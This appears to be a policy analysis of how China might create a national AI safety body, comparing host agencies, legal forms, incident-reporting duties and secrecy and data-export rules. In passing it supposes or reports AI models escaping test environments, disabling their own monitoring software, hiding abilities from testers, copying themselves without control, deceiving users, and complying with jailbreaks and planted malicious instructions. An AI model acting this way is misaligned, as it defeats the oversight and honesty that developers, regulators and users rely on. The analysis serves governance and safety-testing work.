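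Asia Society expects that talks with Washington could push China to concentrate testing in a smaller, stronger group of CnAISDA's members, and it would welcome that. Such a group would fit more easily under the NDRC than under the CAC, which has no organisation in CnAISDA. The NDRC's work on the AI law is further evidence for it as host. On the evidence so far, the NDRC is the most likely host of a national safety body, with the CAC keeping the final say on public release. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese model could quickly make the security ministries more likely hosts.

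As of December 2026, the candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Legal power over developers | Technical staff | Access to top leaders | Money | Experience with foreign officials | Conflict between promoting and restraining AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Strong for public services | Standards and cyber experts; would need outside testers | Short line through Cai Qi | No known fund for capability tests | Little on technical matters | Low on growth, but censorship competes for attention |
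| NDRC | Indirect; the AI law could add to it | Few; would borrow from CnAISDA's members | He Lifeng, Ding Xuexiang and Premier Li Qiang | Strongest of the six | Some, helped by He Lifeng's American contacts | High: leads AI Plus |
| MIIT | Signs the rules; its own tests are voluntary | Strongest: CAICT and a second centre | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Industrial programmes | Some | High: responsible for industry |
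| Ministry of Science and Technology | Weak since 2023 | Ties to researchers; no known test centre | Ding Xuexiang's commission | Research funds | Good: sent a vice-minister to the 2023 summit | Fairly high: seeks technological breakthroughs |
| Ministry of State Security | Powers against espionage; no known right to test models | Intelligence and cyber specialists | Probably good, through security channels | Not public | Unsuited to open exchange | Low, but strong pull towards secrecy |
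| Ministry of Public Security | Strong over company networks | Network and cybercrime specialists | Less clear | Not public | Little known on AI | Low |

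## What form the body could take, and how each form would handle one case

The NDRC, the most likely host, could take on a safety body in several ways. It could pay for a small office to run CnAISDA, or it could open a new administration with its own inspectors. Another host would have the same options, which differ in how many people the body would employ, whether it would have authority over companies, and how many officials would have to approve it.

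| Form | Act that would create it | Staff | Powers | Chinese precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA with a secretariat | Agreement among the members, with a ministry's backing | A small office; the scientists stay with the members | None over companies | CnAISDA itself |
| One member as national testing centre | Notice from one or more ministries | The member's existing testers | Tests models; a regulator has to act on the results | None needed |
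| New public institution under a ministry | Approval of its duties and posts by the Party's central staffing office | Its own testers | Technical work; can give orders only if a law says so | CNCERT, under the CAC |
| New administration under a ministry | Party reform plan and a State Council plan that the legislature approves | Civil servants, with a testing centre below them | Inspections and orders, as far as the law allows | National Data Administration, under the NDRC |
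| Party commission or leading group with its own office | Decision of the Party leadership | Senior leaders, a small office and borrowed experts | Instructs ministries, which then deal with companies | Central Science and Technology Commission |

A secretariat for CnAISDA would be the easiest option to set up. The association is not formally part of the government, as Sheehan notes, so a host could give it a director, a budget and a few staff without asking the legislature. Foreign institutes would have a point of contact, but companies would still have no obligations to the secretariat.

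A ministry could name one member of the network as the national testing centre with little more than a notice, and could withdraw the title just as easily. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are the obvious candidates. The chosen centre would get more work and probably more money, but it would have no power over developers until a regulator agreed to act on its results. The network was set up to avoid a contest between its members, and those not chosen might become less willing to share their methods.

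A new public institution would have its own testers and no other business to protect. The host would need the consent of the Party's central staffing office, which controls how many posts each state organisation has and what they are for. Public institutions can't normally give orders, but a law can make an exception. China's securities regulator was formally a public institution until 2023, yet it could license brokers and punish fraud because the Securities Law gave it those powers.

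An administration under a ministry is a government agency with its own head and civil servants. It would probably leave the testing to a technical centre below it, much as the CAC leaves emergency response to CNCERT.

A Party commission is the only one of the five forms that would outrank every ministry, and the leadership can create one without the legislature's approval. The leadership can open a new office for the commission or have an existing ministry serve as its office, as it did with the science ministry in 2023. A leading group, such as the one on semiconductors whose office the NDRC reportedly hosts, is a lighter version of a commission. Both need few staff because they work through the ministries, and neither has its own laboratories.

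### The National Data Administration as a precedent

The National Data Administration shows how an agency of this kind is created. The Party's Central Committee first adopted a plan to reform Party and state institutions in early 2023. On 7 March, Xiao Jie, the secretary-general of the State Council, presented the government's part of it to the legislature. Xiao's *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明* (2023) lists data management among the fields to be reorganised, alongside science, financial regulation, rural development, intellectual property and ageing. The legislature approved the plan three days later in substantially the same form, according to Backer's *国务院机构改革方案 (State Council Institutional Reform Plan)* (2023). On 16 March the Party published the full text of the wider reform plan, *党和国家机构改革方案* (2023). The new administration opened a little over seven months later, on 25 October, according to Xinhua's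 *China inaugurates national data administration* (2023).

The National Data Bureau is a deputy-ministry-level agency under the NDRC, according to Inside Privacy's *China Reveals Plan to Establish a National Data Bureau* (2023). It is half a rank below the CAC, so a safety administration of the same rank could not give orders to the CAC, MIIT or the police.

SESEC lists what the new agency took from the CAC:

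- drawing up plans for "Digital China", the national programme for digital technology
- coordinating the use of digital technology in public services and social governance
- promoting smart cities

The NDRC also handed over some of its duties. The CAC lost mostly planning and promotion work, and kept its authority over data security, which companies have reason to fear. A safety administration would need a say in whether a model may go on the market, which the CAC has much more reason to defend than planning and promotion. The 2023 transfer is therefore encouraging evidence that the leadership can take work away from the CAC, but weak evidence that it would take away this power.

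The results so far are mixed. Companies have reportedly resisted the agency's inventory of their data, according to Asia Society, and the agency is still writing basic rules. On 26 November 2026 it published draft opinions that would apply a system of property rights to the data AI developers use, with public comments due by 6 December, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026).

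To overcome similar resistance, a safety administration would need a legal right of access to unreleased models from the start. It would also find recruiting harder than the data agency did, because the data agency could take over officials along with their duties, while most people who know how to test a frontier model work in institutes and companies.

### Local AI bureaus

Several local governments have opened AI bureaus. *多地“人工智能局”挂牌，如何办成实事？* (Xie Hui, 2026) names four: an AI and robotics office in Shenzhen's Longgang district, an AI bureau in Wenzhou, an AI development bureau in Zhuhai, and a bureau for "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines) in Foshan's Shunde district.

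The bureaus promote industry, and safety testing does not appear among their tasks. A company with an AI project may have to go to separate departments for computing power, data, money and places to try out its product, and the bureau is meant to coordinate them. It also introduces companies that have models or robots to factories and public services that could use them. Under Shunde's "Intelligent Robots 100" plan, robot makers have put systems such as automated sorting into local production lines. Xie, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, wants to judge the bureaus by how companies fare, whether projects go ahead and how well the industry develops.

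These bureaus could one day serve as local branches of a national AI administration. They would be awkward branches for a safety body, though, because an official who has just found a robot maker its first customers would have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to warn them that the robot isn't safe.

### What a national AI law might say

A national AI law could settle the matter by naming the authority in charge. China still had no such law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In the preface to its legislative plan for the year, published in May, the State Council promises to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. But AI is not among the 14 draft laws it listed for submission to the legislature, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). In its own plan, the legislature tells the bodies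 concerned to proceed with research and drafting, but sets no date for reviewing a text. *Legal Daily*'s *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) includes the passages on AI legislation from both plans.

Officials have since sounded more urgent. In July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, called for stronger monitoring of AI risks and faster legislation. He also forecast four trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks by 2030, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, described work on a basic law to provide the framework and on more specific rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for supervised trials, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. Neither account names the agency that would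 enforce the law.

Two scholars interviewed by *Legal Daily* differ on what legislation should come first. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, favours rules for particular fields now and a unified law once the state understands the technology, its uses and its own regulatory experience well enough. Within three to five years, he wants to move algorithm filing and safety assessments from ministerial rules into higher-ranking law, which would probably strengthen the CAC, since it runs both. Dai Xin, of Peking University, thinks the law should concentrate on the overall framework, including who has the power to decide each kind of question and by what procedure. A safety body needs a law that settles those questions more than it needs the changes Zhi proposes.

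Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with AI but refers only to "the state" and names no specific authority. It covers risk monitoring, security supervision, ethical norms and support for research, data resources and computing power, according to the translation in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. Zou Xuegeng, the law professor whose article Cowhig translates, reads this as building security into the whole process of innovation, which would presumably include the months before a release. However, AI Safety in China notes that the provision is in a chapter on support and promotion.

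The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a much bolder proposal in its model law of August 2023. Article 12 of the first version, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would create a National AI Office responsible for both the development and management of AI. Other departments, including military ones, would cooperate with it.

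The Office would lead the drafting of a "negative list" of AI products and services that could do serious harm if someone attacked, altered or misused them. Developing or providing anything on the list would require a permit, while everything else would only require filing. The Office would have 10 working days to check that an application was complete and 45 days to decide, which it could extend by 10. It could suspend a permit after a major accident or repeated ones, and revoke it if the developer failed to fix the problems. A developer would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the risk.

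The permit covers research and development as well as public services, so the model law would apply to a dangerous AI model inside a company, where the CAC's test doesn't apply. It would be stricter than anything in force in December 2026. It would also give the same office both promotion and control, which is the NDRC's conflict of interest too. Article 12 doesn't say which ministry the Office would belong to or what rank it would have. The model law is a proposal by scholars and has no official status.

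A group that includes Zhang and Yang wrote a rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. According to the translators' summary, it sets out who is liable when people misuse AI and lets developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. Caixin's page also links to an October 2026 article about a draft from Zhejiang University.

The drafters of the two older texts agree on some of the dangers. Zhou Hui, who led the Academy's work, and Zhang Linghan later wrote an article in *Science* with experts from industry, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to *AI Safety in China*, they praise Chinese rules for exempting research and the open release of models, and argue for simplifying the rules, perhaps through a single law. But they warn of extreme risks from the misuse of open models and recommend "a more cautious approach" at the frontier. Since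 staff of two leading developers co-wrote the article, the industry may not be united against a limited duty to test the most capable models before release.

### What the leadership has asked for

The Party's strongest statement is still the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, which called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Elmgren and Guest point out that this call appears in a part of the text about large threats to public safety, such as natural disasters, which suggests the leaders had more in mind than forbidden content. But *zhidu*, the Chinese word for "system" in that sentence, normally means a set of rules and arrangements, so the ministries could carry out the instruction without creating a new organisation. The sentence also mentions cybersecurity, which strengthens the CAC's claim to the subject.

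Later policy statements include more functions. According to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), the State Council's AI Plus document calls for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. The same article reports that Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 called for laws and risk monitoring, and for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide the technology. A new agency could do all of this, but several existing agencies could too.

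The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, points in the same direction. Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, presented the AI law as part of the plan's legal foundation, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Wang Ruomeng has said that China will keep encouraging open AI development under the plan. Demand for supervision has become more specific since 2024. The minister of state security, rather than the top leadership, has come closest to requesting an organisation, by proposing a supervision platform.

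### When the state could reorganise

The government reorganised the State Council in 1982 and 1988, and has done so every five years since. The 2023 round was the ninth, by the count Backer quotes. The last two rounds each came in the March after a Party congress. In 2018 the Party turned its leading group on cyberspace into the current commission, and in 2023 it created the data agency and the science commission.

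If the pattern of past dates holds, the next round will come in March 2028, after the congress due in the autumn of 2027. The leadership texts on AI do not mention such a round. It would be the natural time to create a new administration, and by then the leaders would also have seen how far the AI law had progressed.

The government could set up a smaller body sooner. In December 2024, between two rounds of government restructuring, the NDRC opened a department for the "low-altitude economy", which covers drones and other low-flying aircraft. The civil aviation regulator later added a department for low-altitude safety, which *Global Times* counts as the second national body in the field. The NDRC could open an AI safety department in the same way. However, the state gave responsibility for low-altitude growth to the planners and safety to the existing regulator. The same division for AI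 would put the NDRC in charge of growth and the CAC in charge of safety.

China could set up a secretariat, a designated centre, a public institution or a Party leading group at any time. A serious incident would be the most likely reason to create a leading group.

### The case of an unreleased model

Suppose a Chinese company plans to publish the weights of a new model in three weeks. Its engineers tell the model to break into a simulated corporate network, move from machine to machine and take over the server that controls the rest. This would take a skilled attacker about two days. The model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. The company has not yet offered the model to the public.

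As of December 2026, no rule clearly requires the company to tell anyone. The CAC's measures exempt models that the public can't use, and TC260's emergency guide deals with incidents, whereas a simulated attack has harmed nobody. Wang Ruomeng has said that developers should disclose safety risks, which would cover this case if it became law. National pride would also make it harder for an official to argue for a delay. When Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was released with 2.8 trillion parameters, *Global Times* celebrated it as the world's largest open-source model.

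If the body were CnAISDA with a secretariat, the company might inform CAICT, whose safety commitments it may have signed, or a scientist it knows at Tsinghua, or it might keep quiet. If it came forward, the secretariat could ask the Shanghai AI Laboratory to repeat the test, but the company would then have to give its best model to a competitor. The laboratory has experience with agents. *AI Safety in China* describes a study in which it put 21 models into situations where copying themselves might seem useful, and more than half showed a tendency to do so without control.

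Even if the laboratory confirmed the result, only the company could delay the release. The association could still try to warn the leadership through its experts. According to Elmgren and Guest, Andrew Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi. A warning from Yao might reach a senior official within days, but nobody would have a duty to reply.

If a ministry had made CAICT the national testing centre, the company would at least know whom to contact. CAICT would then have to test thoroughly. Suppose it made 10 attempts with a slightly different network and the model failed every time. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would fail 10 times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the result would prove very little. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 4%. But each attempt may take hours and a lot of computing power, and the weights are due to be released in three weeks.

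CAICT would send its findings to MIIT, which could ask the company to delay the release. MIIT would have to ask the CAC for a binding order, and the CAC's authority over weights posted abroad is doubtful. If MIIT thought the model too important to hold back, CAICT's engineers would have no obvious way to appeal.

A public institution under the NDRC would have no model of its own to sell, so the company would have less reason to worry about its secrets. If the AI law obliged developers to report such results and gave the institution access to the model, the institution would learn of the case in time and could repeat the test with its own staff. Without those clauses, it would have to wait to be told, as CAICT would. The NDRC could put pressure on the company through funding and computing power, but it would weigh the institution's report against its own AI Plus targets.

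An administration with powers like those in the Academy's model law could order the company to wait while a technical centre repeated the test. MIIT might object that foreign rivals would use the time to win customers. The head of the administration could not overrule a minister, so the NDRC's chair would have to take up the argument, and Ding Xuexiang or someone above him might have to settle it. The important difference from the weaker forms is that the company could not publish the weights while the ministries were still arguing.

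A Party commission would probably hear of the case late, because its information comes up through the ministries and someone lower down would first have to judge the result serious. After that, it could act faster than any of the other forms. Its office could have the Shanghai laboratory and state security specialists repeat the test in secret, and a written comment from the chair would be enough to make the CAC or the police intervene. The commission could do this for one alarming model, but could hardly do it for every new release.

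| Form | Who learns of the result | Who repeats the test | Who can delay the release | Who decides if ministries disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA with a secretariat | Whichever member the company chooses to tell | A member, if the company agrees | The company | Nobody in particular; an expert may reach a leader |
| CAICT as national testing centre | CAICT, then MIIT | CAICT | The company; the CAC if it claims authority over weights | Zhang Guoqing and Cai Qi, or someone above them |
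| Public institution under the NDRC | The institution, reliably only with a legal duty to report | Its own testers | The company, under pressure from the NDRC; the CAC as above | Ding Xuexiang and Cai Qi, or Xi |
| Administration under the NDRC | The administration, through compulsory reports | Its technical centre | The administration, if the AI law says so | The same leaders, but the model waits |
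| Party commission with its own office | The office, after a ministry reports | Testers it chooses, perhaps in secret | A ministry, on the commission's instruction | The commission |

A large Chinese company would probably hold back almost any model if a senior official telephoned and asked. The body's form still matters, because the official has to hear about the result before the release date and believe it, which requires a duty to report and a competent tester. A public institution could supply both with the right clauses in the AI law, and it wouldn't have to wait for 2028.

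The law could also impose a fixed pause whenever a developer reported a result above a set limit. In this case, a pause of 45 days, the period the model law allows for a permit decision, would give testers time for their 30 attempts and the ministries time to discuss any disagreements. The pause would matter more than the choice between a centre, an institution and an administration, because the company can't take the weights back once other people have downloaded them.

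## What secrecy and censorship rules would let the body learn and share

A pause before release would help only if companies told the body about worrying results, and China does not yet have an AI law that could require them to. Until it does, the body would depend on reporting rules written for hacked networks and faulty software. Rules on state secrets, data exports and publication would limit whom the body could tell.

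### What companies already have to report

The general duty to report comes from Article 27 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, under which a company that runs a network must respond to incidents and "report the matter to the relevant main oversight departments" (CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The CAC set out the procedure in measures that took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Mayer Brown's law firm summary, *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), these measures add no new substantive duties.

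The deadlines are short, as the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* shows.

| Who has the incident | First report goes to | Deadline | Next step for the two gravest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | The authority that protects the sector, and the police | 1 hour | The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, within half an hour |
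| Central government body or its subordinate organisation | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | The CAC, within 1 hour |
| Any other network operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The CAC, within 1 hour |

Lawyers disagree about which cybersecurity incidents must be reported. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) applies the duty only to incidents at or above the "relatively large" level, such as those affecting the personal data of more than a million people. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* applies the reporting deadlines to every incident. The translated text of the measures supports Morgan Lewis' reading, because section 4 mentions only the top three of the four incident levels.

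Companies can report through channels including a hotline, a website and an email address. According to the CAC's published answers about the measures, the website and email address are on the domain of CNCERT, the emergency response centre. The first report describes the damage, the likely cause and any software flaws the attacker used. The company has another 24 hours to add anything it cannot assess at once, and must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

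Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and copies the records of two million customers from another company's network. That company would have four hours to tell the provincial office. It is less clear whether the developer would also have to report, since its own network is undamaged. The measures define an incident by the harm it does, so they would not cover the unreleased model's simulated break-in or a model that hid its abilities from its testers.

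A second set of rules, in force since September 2021, covers flaws in software and hardware before anyone has exploited them. The full text is in an appendix to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). Under Article 7, a company that learns of a flaw in a product it provides must send the details to MIIT within two days. MIIT's platform passes them on at once to CNCERT and to a national notification centre run by the police. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still gives the two-day deadline.

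The two-day duty to report flaws applies only to the company that provides the product. Article 10 merely encourages others who find flaws to report them, and this would include a safety body that discovered a flaw in someone else's software. Some accounts overstate the duty, including that of Temple-Raston (2024), a journalist who writes that any business in China must report any coding flaw.

An AI company would probably have to report a weakness that let outsiders take over its agent, because the agent is software and the weakness is an ordinary security flaw. The rules fit a model's tendency to deceive or resist shutdown much less well. A developer could reasonably argue that such a tendency is a property of the model, with no faulty code to repair, and not report it.

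### Reporting a misbehaving model to a censor

A developer might hesitate to report an incident even if the law were clear. Suppose it wants help finding out why an agent switched off its own monitoring software, and it has 10,000 conversations that could explain it. Forty of them contain insults about a Party leader. If the developer sends all the conversations to the CAC, it gives evidence of those insults to the agency that decides whether it can release its next chatbot to the public.

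The CAC's content standard tolerates some bad answers, so forty in 10,000 would not by themselves make a model fail. The company's lawyers would still want to read the conversations first, and would struggle to do so in four hours. They might remove the political ones, which would also remove the evidence that the agent misbehaved only when a conversation turned to politics.

Under section 11 of the incident measures, a company that took suitable precautions and reported properly may receive a lighter penalty or none. Section 10 provides for heavier penalties if a late or false report causes serious harm. The leniency in section 11 covers the incident itself but does not clearly extend to forbidden material that officials come across in the evidence.

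Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law looks more promising. Information that regulators obtain through their cybersecurity duties must serve cybersecurity and "shall not be used for any other purposes". This might keep a safety report away from the censors if the law did not also regulate content. But Article 49 requires network operators to delete forbidden material that their users publish, keep records and report it, so officials could argue that acting on a political answer in the report is itself a cybersecurity purpose.

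Daily Security Review's *China Tightens Cyber Rules, Forcing One-Hour Reporting for Major Incidents* points to a similar overlap between safety and political problems in the incident measures, where officials grade an incident partly by the reach and visibility of online content. TC260's emergency guide for AI has the same overlap, so a company reporting under these rules cannot easily separate the two kinds of problem.

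The best option is a testing centre that does not regulate content, and an institution under the NDRC could fill that role. The law creating it could forbid staff to pass on political material found in a safety report. The centre would tell the CAC whether the model had a dangerous ability but would not share the conversations. Article 47 already requires cybersecurity officials to protect trade secrets, so a promise of confidentiality would have a precedent in Chinese law.

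Aviation offers a working model. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it in time. Pilots accept the arrangement because NASA, unlike the regulator, does not suspend licences.

A separate centre could not guarantee a company's safety. No Chinese office can promise to keep a secret from the Party, and Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security protect national security and investigate crimes. But a separate centre would remove the most immediate worry, that the officials reading a company's report will also review its next filing. Companies will probably report more to an office that has nothing to gain from the political material.

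### State secrets, work secrets and university experts

Once the body had a result, it would have to decide who in China could see it. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, sets three levels of secrecy and allows access only to people who need the information for their work. The revision also added Article 64, which requires agencies to protect "work secrets". These are matters that are not state secrets but that an agency produces or obtains in doing its job and whose disclosure would have some adverse effect.

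A method for shutting down part of the power grid could well be a state secret, while a memo recording that MIIT and the CAC disagree about a model could be a work secret. Work secrets are the more awkward category for a safety body, because almost any bad test result would have some adverse effect on somebody if disclosed. An official takes little personal risk by withholding a result, but might have to justify sharing it.

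This would weaken the body where it most needs help, because many of the people who can judge a frontier model work at universities and laboratories. A professor might design a test and then be unable to see the results. If the body cleared the professor for secret work, the professor would need official permission under the secrecy law to travel abroad. CnAISDA's best-known scientists are useful partly because they travel and talk to foreigners, so China could lose some of its foreign contacts by clearing them.

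Existing law allows information sharing in neighbouring fields. Article 3 of the vulnerability rules requires the departments concerned to share information about flaws in real time. Under Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law, the CAC must promote sharing between government departments, operators of critical infrastructure and research institutions. Neither provision covers the behaviour of a model that has not been connected to a network or built into a product, but the AI law could include similar provisions that do.

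The body could also keep fewer things secret. For example, it could restrict the details of an attack and the name of the target to a few cleared staff, while letting university experts see the success rate and the model's general approach. This would fit the wording of the secrecy law, which calls for information to remain available for reasonable use, but perhaps not the habits of the officials who apply it.

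Information may pass too easily to the intelligence service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concludes that the Ministry of State Security exploits software flaws that companies and researchers submit to the government. Cary and Del Rosso argue in *Sleight of hand* (2023) that China turns software flaws into weapons, and Temple-Raston reports an Atlantic Council finding that state-sponsored hackers receive the submissions. The security company Recorded Future, in *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, describes the rules as giving the state first access to flaws that nobody else knows about.

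These sources are all American and cover a subject that both governments keep secret, so they cannot show how often a submitted flaw is used in an attack. But the official route to MIIT, CNCERT and the police is public, and Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, called such flaws "a national strategic resource" in a 2017 speech that the Atlantic Council quotes. A safety body would find many more of them than a human team, because it would be testing AI models for the ability to find flaws.

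Foreign institutes would therefore want to know what happened to each flaw. The body could promise to report each one to the product's maker first and then publish how long the repair took. Consistently quick repairs would make the flaws less valuable to spies, though the published record would not prove that state security had never seen them.

### A test that finds an unknown flaw

Suppose the body tests whether a Chinese model can break into a copy of a hospital's network. The model succeeds by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a European company's remote-access software. Hospitals in many countries use the same software, so staff want to warn the company. They also want to tell the British institute what the model can do.

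They may tell the European company straight away. Article 6 of the vulnerability rules encourages people to notify a product's maker, and Article 9(7), which bans sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations, makes an exception for the maker. The British institute is not the maker, so it would have to wait until the flaw was public. If the European company provides the software in China, it must then report the flaw to MIIT within two days.

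Going to a foreign maker first can still be risky. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the world's software relies on, and told its maintainers. The Atlantic Council praises this as responsible disclosure. MIIT thought it should have been told sooner and suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud on the threat-sharing platform for six months. A body under a ministry would probably tell MIIT at the same time as the maker, even if the rules didn't require it.

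The other findings need different treatment.

| Finding | Who may receive it abroad before a repair | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the flaw | The maker of the software | Anyone, together with the repair |
| Working attack code | At most the maker, as proof | Still risky: Article 9(4) bans tools meant for attacks |
| Real data from the hospital | Nobody without checking the export rules | The same |
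| The model's success rate | Foreign institutes, if it is neither a state secret nor a work secret and does not reveal the flaw | Foreign institutes, with a fuller explanation |
| The design of the test | The same, after removing the flaw and the hospital's details | The same |

Several laws restrict sending data out of China. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal information and "important data" in the country, and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, also controls important data held by other organisations. It covers data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked, and sets stricter rules for "core" data. A large hospital's patient records and network plans could easily fall under these laws, so the body should build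 its copy of the network from invented data.

Scores and test designs face fewer obstacles. In March 2024 the CAC exempted academic cooperation data from the security assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. Organisations need not treat data as important unless the authorities have notified them or published a designation. The body could therefore send a table of success rates to a foreign university without an assessment, unless a ministry had designated data on the dangerous abilities of Chinese models as important.

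The choice of foreign partner could also matter. Article 36 of the Data Security Law bans giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. The EU AI Office has the power to enforce law, but the British institute does not. A Chinese lawyer might therefore clear a file for the British institute but ask for official approval before sending it to the EU AI Office.

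Publishing the result in China would fall under other articles of the Cybersecurity Law. Anyone who breaks the rules on releasing information about flaws or attacks can be fined up to one million yuan in serious cases, or lose the right to operate. Article 53 puts the CAC in charge of coordinating official warnings. In 2019 the CAC also proposed barring Chinese organisations from disclosing detailed threat information, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The proposal was a draft with no legal force, but it shows how cautious the regulator can be about such details.

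A recent disclosure shows that publication is possible. AI Safety in China reports that researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a flaw in the agent OpenClaw and published it with a repair, following the order that the vulnerability rules prescribe. The same approach should work for a flaw that a model discovers, as long as somebody can repair it. It would not help with a dangerous ability in a model whose weights are already public.

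Foreign restrictions also reduce the exchange of information. The Atlantic Council found that Qihoo 360, a Chinese company, reported 691 flaws to Microsoft before mid-2020 and 11 after. The United States had put the company on its Entity List in June 2020, more than a year before China's vulnerability rules took effect, and the Council considers the listing a more likely cause of the drop than the rules. It found no significant effect of the rules by 2022 in most of the other software it studied.

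### Censored models and the politics of testing them

Political control affects how a model responds to a tester's questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, whereas OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3% of the time. Several of the models were old when the study appeared, so the exact rates may have changed. The gap is so large that chance or general caution is unlikely to explain it.

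Political training may also damage abilities that have nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on programs that DeepSeek's R1 had written. About 19% of the programs had serious security flaws when the request was neutral, compared with about 27% when it mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, although the task was the same. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended side effect of training. It is one company's test of one model, but a safety body ought to repeat it, because a hospital in Lhasa, for example, could end up with less secure software.

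A Chinese body could find that hard to publish, because it would have to say in public that political training might be making a national champion's code less secure. Tests of honesty would cause a similar problem. If a model's training data plainly covered the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square but the model answers that it has no information about it, the model has learned to deceive its user, yet the CAC could count that answer as a success.

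A combined score would hide how a model handles each kind of request. Suppose a test has 500 forbidden political questions and 500 requests for help with cyberattacks. Model A refuses all the political questions but only 300 of the cyberattack requests, so it scores 80%. Model B refuses 200 political questions and all the cyberattack requests, so it scores 70%. Model A looks safer, even though it helped with 200 cyberattack requests and Model B helped with none. If the body published a separate score for each category, a foreign institute could use the cyberattack scores and ignore the political ones.

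The American testing centre has political interests of its own. In September 2025, when it was called CAISI, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the centre could run the models itself. When testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. The centre reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives.

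Chinese officials reject this kind of report, as Wang Lihong did when she complained about false test results. The objection has some merit for the test of political narratives, because a rival government chose which claims to count as misleading. Asia Society also describes some American assessments of Chinese models as politicised. The objection is much weaker for the tests of malicious requests, because a Chinese laboratory could download the same weights, repeat those tests and publish its own figures.

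Access is a harder dispute because it is unequal. American testers can examine most leading Chinese models in depth, but the leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, so Chinese testers can usually reach those companies' models only through a paid service, if at all. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers want access to the systems they are supposed to evaluate, which people in Washington can easily read as an attempt to obtain American technology.

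### American secrecy and the case for sharing methods

The United States also keeps some information about models' dangerous abilities secret. The American process for judging models' cyber abilities, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, depends on a classified benchmark. A model's result determines whether it is a "covered frontier model" and so falls under the order's request for early access. Asia Society explains that a published threshold could reveal what American agencies can do in attack and defence.

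A foreign government therefore cannot check whether an American model reached the threshold. It cannot find out from the testing centre's publications either, because they have reportedly been paused. A Chinese official who wanted to keep test results secret could now cite the United States as a precedent.

The comparison is limited because no newspaper in China could investigate a decision to withhold results. American journalists learned about the pause within weeks and found former officials willing to discuss the centre, and the British institute has continued to publish results on American models. If a Chinese body published less than CAICT's mostly anonymous findings, outsiders would learn almost nothing.

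Both countries could still exchange methods when they cannot exchange results. Alongside its secret tests, the American nuclear agency worked with Anthropic on classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear questions. According to Asia Society, other developers are receiving the method through an industry forum. This lets them build a similar safeguard while the secret knowledge stays with the government.

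Chinese and American scientists have already openly published safety tests of AI models in biology. According to AI Safety in China, researchers from Peking University, two other Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton built a set of tests from 429 known toxins and viral proteins to see whether AI models that design proteins would reproduce dangerous ones. They got round the safeguards in up to 70% of attempts. A government body might have withheld more detail, since such a test also shows which safeguards fail.

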